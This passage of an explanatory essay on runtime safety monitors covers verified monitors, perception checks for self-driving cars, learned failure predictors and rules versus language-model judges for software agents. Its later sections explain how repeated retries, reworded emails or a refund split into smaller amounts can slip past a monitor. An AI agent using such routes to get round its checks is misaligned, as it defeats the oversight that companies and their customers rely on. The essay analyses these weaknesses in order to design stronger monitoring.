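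| Bohrer and colleagues | The machine is safe while it behaves as modelled | Machine code | Two proof assistants, an arithmetic solver, memory isolation, drivers and sensors |

For a new machine, an engineer has to supply a model and its *invariants*, which are facts that stay true each time the controller runs. Bohrer and colleagues report that, for models like theirs, the proof is then typically automatic. Most of the effort therefore goes into the tools, which other projects can reuse.

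Developers have also verified monitors for more general languages. VeriMon is a verified monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which can express rules such as "the drone reaches every waypoint within that waypoint's own time limit". One proof of such a monitor can cover many conditions. Developers who generate the running program from definitions in a proof assistant normally have to trust the generator. Hupel and Nipkow replace that generator with a verified compiler in *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML* (2018).

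Copilot instead generates a separate C program for each specification. Engineers can verify such a generator once, or check each program it produces against its specification. Checking each program lets the generator keep changing, but the check may fail on a correct program. Bohrer and colleagues chose a verified compiler partly because they consider such checks brittle.

### Calculating the safe region beforehand

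Engineers can also do the hard calculation while designing the machine, so the monitor only has to look up a value or evaluate a short formula. The Simplex ellipsoid is one example.

Suppose the delivery drone's stopping distance depends on its speed and the weight of its parcel, but no simple formula describes the relationship. Before the drone enters service, engineers could simulate the fallback for every combination of 256 distances from the fence, 256 speeds and 64 weights, and record one bit for each to show whether the drone stays inside. The table would have about 4.2 million entries and occupy 512 kilobytes. If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, one computer would need nearly five days. In flight, the monitor rounds each reading in the less favourable direction and looks up a single bit.

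An assessor doesn't have to trust the simulation program, because a second, simpler program can check the table. For each entry marked safe, it calculates only one step of braking, in every wind that the model allows. The drone must stay inside the fence throughout that step and finish it either stationary or in another entry marked safe. If every safe entry passes, a drone that starts in one can never cross the fence while the fallback is in control, however the engineers built the table.

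Engineers trust the lookup code, the stored table, the model and the sensors while the system is operating. A single corrupted bit could change an entry's label from unsafe to safe, so the table needs protection, such as a checksum.

Tables become impractical as the number of quantities grows. Adding position and speed in a second direction would multiply the size of this table by 65,536, to 32 gigabytes, and adding a third direction would bring it to about 2 million gigabytes. The shape of an ellipsoid covering the same three positions and three speeds can be described with only 21 numbers, but an ellipsoid fixed in advance may leave out much of the safe region, as happened with Bak, Johnson and colleagues' pendulum.

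### Has the complexity only moved?

A sceptic could object that these methods just move the complexity into the compiler, the specification, the physical model and the sensors. The usual reply is that engineers can check those once and at leisure, while a monitor must decide in a fraction of a second.

The reply works best for the compiler and the proof tools, because they don't change during a flight and many projects can share the work of verifying them. But the cores of the two proof assistants behind VeriPhy have about 12,000 lines, far more than a 32-line monitor. They are well tested, and Bohrer and colleagues point out that a false safety proof would get through only if the cores of both the original prover and the proof assistant behind its checker failed at once. However, the team had to translate some definitions from one proof assistant to the other by hand, and a mistake there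 could undermine the result.

Engineers can also take their time reviewing a specification, but they may still miss mistakes, as the bound on obstacle height shows. Proving that the specification meets a separate goal helps. If an engineer mistakenly wrote d ≥ εV/2 in the robot's model, the proof that the robot never hits the obstacle would fail. But no proof would reveal that the goal itself was incomplete, for instance because it ignored people approaching from the side.

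Checking a physical model once isn't enough, because brakes wear out and winds change. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the model is adequate. ModelPlex therefore keeps checking the model while the machine runs, but it may detect a problem too late. The robot's model assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at one metre per second would cover 22 centimetres between two checks, and the robot might need only 5.5 centimetres of clearance to keep driving. The monitor can detect that the model no longer fits, but VeriPhy's guarantee ends at that point. Mitsch and Platzer can prove their fallback safe after such a failure only if they assume a limit on how far the real machine departs from the model.

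The reply is weakest for sensors, because a sensor that worked on the test bench can fail in service. VeriPhy's proof assumes that every reading is exact. The test robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 centimetres, which the team covered with a safety margin. But it also detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, even against a white background. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose state the monitor can't observe exactly. That helps with slightly wrong readings, but not with obstacles the sensor misses altogether.

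In Certified Control, the digital signature shows only that the controller hasn't altered a reading, not that the reading is correct. The controller and the monitor depend on the same scanner, so a scanner fault belongs in M, the term for shared causes. Jackson's team suggests giving the monitor its own sensor and having the certificate specify where to point it. The monitor would then have independent readings and would hardly need to grow, because the controller would still do the searching.

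## Monitors that must perceive or learn

The monitors described so far check quantities that a sensor measures fairly directly, such as a position or a distance. Some dangers can't be detected this way. A monitor has to find a pedestrian itself to notice that a car's software has missed one, and it has to interpret an email to notice that the email gives away a client's secret. The best programs for both jobs are neural networks, so the monitor may become as complicated as the component it checks.

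This makes the third and fourth premises of the argument conflict, because a monitor simple enough to verify may be too simple to recognise the danger.

The reliability argument is also weaker for these monitors. Littlewood and Rushby's bound multiplies the component's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Nobody would claim that a network for finding pedestrians is perfect, so the probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound is no lower than the component's own failure rate. Engineers can still measure what share of the component's failures the monitor catches. If it catches 95%, undetected failures become 20 times rarer, provided the test conditions match those on the road. A simple monitor with a probability of imperfection of 10<sup>−3</sup> lowers the bound by a factor of 1,000.

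### Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

One response is to give the monitor a narrower job. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies Sha's architecture to a car's perception, an approach the Illinois group has also called synergistic redundancy. The paper examines four fatal crashes of self-driving or driver-assistance systems for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system didn't detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

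To check that a car will avoid obstacles, a monitor must detect which parts of the road are occupied, but it doesn't need to identify what occupies them. The result is the same whether it treats the obstacles separately or as one combined region. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. The monitor can therefore do without classification, the part of perception that most needs a neural network.

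Bansal and colleagues use Depth Clustering, an existing program that works on readings from a LiDAR scanner. It calculates the slope from each laser reflection to the next. A flat road gives shallow slopes and the front of an obstacle gives steep ones, so a threshold of 10 degrees separates them. Because this is plain geometry, the team could work out when the program is bound to detect something. For the scanner in their simulation, it always detects an obstacle y metres high at a distance of x metres if

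y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

An obstacle 75 centimetres high, about the height of a saloon car's boot, satisfies this up to 21.2 metres away. The car must be able to stop within that distance, less a margin of 10 centimetres, which leaves D = 21.1 metres. With braking a and a total delay of L seconds, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)<sup>2</sup> + 2aD) − aL.

With a at 7.5 metres per second squared and L at 10 milliseconds, v is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. That delay is optimistic, since the paper reports that Depth Clustering alone takes about 40 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. A delay of 250 milliseconds reduces the limit to 58 kilometres per hour. Lower obstacles reduce it more. For a person lying in the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, the guarantee starts only 9 metres away, and the car would have to stay below about 41 kilometres per hour even with the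 10-millisecond delay.

The monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the driving software's list. It brakes only if the software has missed an obstacle that the car might hit before it could stop.

The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The detector located 7,402 of them adequately, according to an automatic comparison. The team examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and the other ten to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes. This is encouraging, but the team judged its own disputed cases, and many of the 7,565 obstacles must be the same vehicle counted again a fraction of a second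 later, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. It assumes that each laser beam returns from the first solid object it meets, which isn't true in fog. The team's rule of thumb is to reduce the maximum speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog.

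Bansal and colleagues didn't analyse false alarms, which they consider a matter of performance rather than safety. That view is hard to accept when the fallback is an emergency stop. If the scanner reports an obstacle that isn't there, the driving software will correctly leave it off its list of obstacles, and the monitor will brake hard, risking a rear-end collision.

### Checking what the detector reports

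A monitor can avoid perception by checking the detector's output for signs of trouble. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a rule for such a monitor in a temporal logic for continuous signals. Whenever the detector classes an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must report that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object stays in range. A tool turned the rule into a C++ monitor that used under a megabyte of memory and less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

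The evaluation used 200 simulated drives, 100 ordinary and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without warning in 31 of the difficult drives, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because the detector had lost a person it was tracking at close range. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives.

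These figures are imprecise. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive. At that rate, if each drive lasted a minute, a car would brake unnecessarily about every half-hour. Yang and Wang also counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the safety rule. The monitor checks nearly the same thing, so a high score is less surprising than it looks.

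Both misses were pedestrians whom the detector confidently classed as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects already classed as pedestrians, so it did not apply to them. Yang and Wang propose a further rule, that the detector must never call a real pedestrian a statue. But a monitor on the road could apply this rule only if it had already solved the problem of recognizing pedestrians. For the same reason, it could not catch a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

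### Learned monitors

A monitor that has to interpret the scene can itself be a trained network. Many designs detect unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that a network is most likely to fail on data unlike its training data. The monitor measures how far a new image lies from the training images and raises an alarm if the distance is too great.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared several of these methods on photographs of people. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people. Each monitor then rejected the images it flagged as unsafe, with its threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate. If a monitor works, the detector should find a larger share of the people in the remaining images. With three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the share rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, which is only slightly better than rejecting images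 at random.

This is probably because unfamiliarity is a poor sign of danger, or, in the terms used earlier, has low fidelity. The detector may miss a person half hidden behind a car, though the sight is ordinary, and easily detect a strangely painted lorry. Methods that measure unfamiliarity work better when the images really are strange. On sketches, one of them did better than any other monitor in the comparison.

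Zimmermann and colleagues instead trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network with 86 million parameters, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. That more than halves the misses, but the detector still misses nearly one person in six. The monitor also depends on a large network, and the researchers haven't yet measured the delay this adds.

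The gain was smaller in new conditions. The share rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across six unfamiliar kinds of image, most of them artistic. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts its own results.

A smaller monitor works with less information. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarises a LiDAR detector's internal signals in a few thousand numbers per frame and feeds a short sequence of these summaries to a small network, which is meant to recognise frames where the detector has missed a road user ahead of the car. The network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The last two columns below are calculated from those totals and the published rates.

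| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | about 3,870 | 18% |

An alarm that went off at random would be right 15% of the time. At the strictest of these settings, the monitor would raise an alarm in 79% of all frames, so a car that stopped for every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. Such a signal could reasonably slow the car slightly or mark recordings for engineers to study. The monitor also reads its input from inside the detector, so it can't be independent in the way Fenn and colleagues require.

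Tests on real cars are at an earlier stage. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen with two monitors, one that checks for disagreements between sensors and one for anomalies in the camera image. The camera monitor flagged a person lying in the road ahead of the car, and engineers then used the recording to retrain the car's perception. The evaluation was qualitative and used staged scenes, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

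### What self-driving developers have chosen

In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model proposes the car's path and a separate onboard layer verifies it. Waymo (2026) describes that layer as an independent safety system that is itself "AI-based" and monitors every path the driving model proposes. Waymo has therefore kept the monitor separate from the component it checks but given up at least some of the monitor's simplicity.

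NVIDIA's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is closer to the Illinois approach. It pairs an end-to-end driving network with a "parallel classical safety stack", a second system built by older methods that covers sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes combining the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. A second channel of this kind can be a reduced version of the first, because it only has to drive well enough to recognise a dangerous plan and avoid a crash. Engineers can review its logic more easily than a network's, but a full sensing and planning system is still far larger than any monitor that engineers have proved correct from end to end.

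Both companies can argue that a monitor has to understand the traffic to judge a path through it. A path that passes close to a cyclist may be safe if the cyclist is waiting but dangerous if the cyclist is about to turn. A purely geometric monitor would have to treat both cases alike, so it would either interrupt many safe journeys or allow the dangerous path.

The evidence for a learned monitor then has to be statistical, and much of it has to come from driving on real roads. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have covered over 200 million miles without a driver. If the target is fewer than one death per 100 million miles from a danger that both the driving model and the monitor miss, the same calculation as for aircraft shows that 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without such a death. A large fleet of cars, unlike airliners,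 can therefore collect evidence on the right scale. But the software has presumably changed many times over those miles, and the record covers the driving model and the monitor together, so it can't show how much the monitor contributes.

### When a rejected component can try again

Statistical evidence about a monitor usually concerns one decision at a time, which can be badly misleading. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) examines components that propose something else after a rejection. The paper is a preprint marked as draft version 0.5, so its results may change, but its central calculation is simple enough for anyone to check.

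Suppose a monitor wrongly admits a dangerous proposal with probability α. If the component makes k dangerous proposals in turn and the monitor's mistakes are independent, at least one gets through with probability

1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>.

With α at 5%, this is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Many planners generate a batch of options and carry out the first one that passes, so repeated tries can happen without any attempt to deceive the monitor.

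The risk from retrying is highest when the monitor's mistakes never coincide, not when they are independent. The probabilities then add up, and 20 tries at 5% make an admission certain. Retrying makes no difference if the monitor makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none. An engineer who doesn't know how the mistakes are related can use only the bound kα. Keeping the total to at most 5% over 50 tries would require an error rate of 0.1% per decision and something to stop the component after the fiftieth try.

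Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify a set of actions as safe before it considers any proposal, instead of judging proposals one by one. The component may then carry out any action in that set, and anything else triggers the fallback. The error that matters is the probability that the set contains *any* dangerous action. If that probability is 5%, a dangerous proposal gets through at this step with a probability of at most 5%, however many times the component tries. The paper proves that keeping the set's error probability within a given limit is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that limit for every possible component.

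The delivery drone shows how a monitor can build such a set. Suppose it has only a statistical estimate of the drone's position, say a circle that contains the true position with high confidence. The monitor admits a command only if it would be safe from *every* point in the circle. That check is ordinary arithmetic and adds no statistical error, so the drone can receive a dangerous command only if it is outside the circle. Summed over a whole flight, the probability of a violation is at most

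Γ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the drone is ever outside its circle, and η is the probability that the proof of the fallback and the other design work doesn't hold. Neither term depends on the neural network, so replacing it leaves the limit unchanged.

Γ has to cover the entire flight, so a high probability of being right at each step may not be enough. If a circle is right 99.9% of the time at each step and there are ten steps a second, the separate risks add up to 100% after 100 seconds. Combining quantities causes a similar problem. If a monitor estimates 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are right at once only about half the time.

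The method puts all the uncertainty into the estimate of the drone's state. Engineers have good theories of how large a satellite receiver's errors can be, but no comparable theory of how often a pedestrian-detection network will miss someone in conditions it hasn't encountered before. They would therefore have little basis for choosing Γ for such a network.

### Situations that no monitor can tell apart

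The same draft sets a limit on every monitor, simple or learned. Imagine a car approaching a parked van on an otherwise empty street. In one situation there is nobody behind the van, and the car can safely carry on at 50 kilometres per hour. In the other, a child is about to run out. Three numbers describe how well a monitor copes:

- α is the probability that it admits a dangerous action when the child is there
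- β is the probability that it refuses to let the car carry on when nobody is there
- δ measures how different the two situations look in the monitor's data, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if the data always settles the matter.

When the child is there, the monitor lets the car carry on with a probability of at most α. When nobody is there, it does so with a probability of at least 1 − β. Its decision can depend only on its data, so these two probabilities can't differ by more than δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or

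α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the van hides the child completely, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car continue 99% of the time on the empty street will then also let it continue 99% of the time when the child is there. A proof, more training data or a larger network can't change this, because the sensor readings contain no information about whether the child is there.

The inequality can also be used to calculate what a monitor loses by being simple. Suppose, with invented values, that a camera image almost always distinguishes a child from a plastic bag blowing across the road (δ = 0.999), but a monitor uses only the size and distance of the nearest object, which lowers δ to 0.6. If the monitor may fail to brake for at most one child in 1,000, β must be at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.6, so it will brake for at least about 40% of bags. With the full image, the inequality would allow a monitor that hardly ever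 braked for a bag, but nobody has shown how to build and verify one.

Wan and colleagues point out that a system can still be safe without telling the situations apart. The designers may be able to rule one out in advance, for example by restricting the car to roads fenced off from pedestrians. The car can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as passing the van at 15 kilometres per hour. If there is no such action, it can hand over to the fallback. In each case, the designers accept a less permissive system instead of relying on the monitor for a judgement it can't make.

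### Fixed rules and language-model judges

Software agents raise the same problem in text. Suppose a company lets an agent answer customers' emails and issue refunds. A fixed rule, such as one written in Cedar, can check the fields of a tool call, such as a refund's amount or an email's recipient address, but not whether an email to a permitted address indirectly reveals another customer's medical history. A second language model acting as a judge might detect this. It reads the proposed email, the conversation and a written policy, then answers "allow" or "refuse".

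| | Fixed rule | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| What it can recognise | Anything that depends on named fields and stored facts | Meaning, context and paraphrase, with some errors |
| Evidence that it works | Proof or analysis covering every possible request | Tests on a sample of requests |
| Effect of rewording a request | None, if the fields stay the same | May change the verdict |
| After an update | Engineers can compare the old and new rules completely | Engineers have to repeat the tests |
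| Typical mistake | The rule leaves out a case | The judge misreads a case |

Testing supports only modest claims about a judge. By the same calculation as for reactor protection systems, showing with 95% confidence that a judge admits fewer than 1% of harmful requests takes about 300 harmful examples, and the judge must reject all of them. Showing that it admits fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The examples must also resemble the requests the agent will actually make, which change whenever the company replaces the agent's model.

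Retrying affects the two kinds of monitor differently. A rule with a £100 limit refuses a £450 refund however many times the agent asks. If a judge refuses an email, the agent may reword it and try again, and the judge could wrongly approve any new version. With a 5% error rate and independent mistakes, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions of a harmful email gets through. The mistakes may well be related, since every version has the same meaning, but the company would have to measure that. A simple precaution is to stop after three refusals and pass the case to a person, which keeps the probability at or below 15% however the mistakes are related.

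The weakness of fixed rules is low fidelity. The agent could split the £450 into five refunds of £90, each of which would satisfy the rule. A judge that read the whole conversation might notice this. A rule limiting the total paid to each customer in a month would catch it every time, but somebody has to think of that rule first, and other software has to keep the running total.

A company can use both, but it matters whether the judge can override the rules. If an action has to pass both the rules and the judge, the judge can only remove actions from the permitted set. The claim that no single refund exceeds £100 still depends only on the rule, and an unreliable judge causes some false alarms. If the judge can instead waive a rule when it is confident, the refund limit becomes only as reliable as the judge. Wan and colleagues make the same distinction between using information from the component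 to narrow a certified set, which is harmless, and skipping the check because the component reports high confidence, which amounts to a bypass.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a similar division of labour for vehicles and robots. They would use large general-purpose models as assistants rather than as the trusted core, and would independently check the models' output wherever engineers can specify what a correct answer is. A language model could draft formal rules from a written policy. Tools would then check that the rules are consistent, and engineers would trace each rule back to a requirement. The model would interpret the policy before the system runs, when people have time to correct its mistakes. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements, and its approach can't help with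 a danger that nobody knows how to specify.

To keep emails from revealing secrets, the company may instead have to change how the agent sends them. If the agent can only fill in a name and an order number in approved templates, a fixed rule can check the whole message, but many customers will get an unhelpful reply. Customers get better answers if the agent writes freely and the judge holds doubtful drafts for a member of staff, but the company then depends on the judge to recognise which drafts are doubtful.
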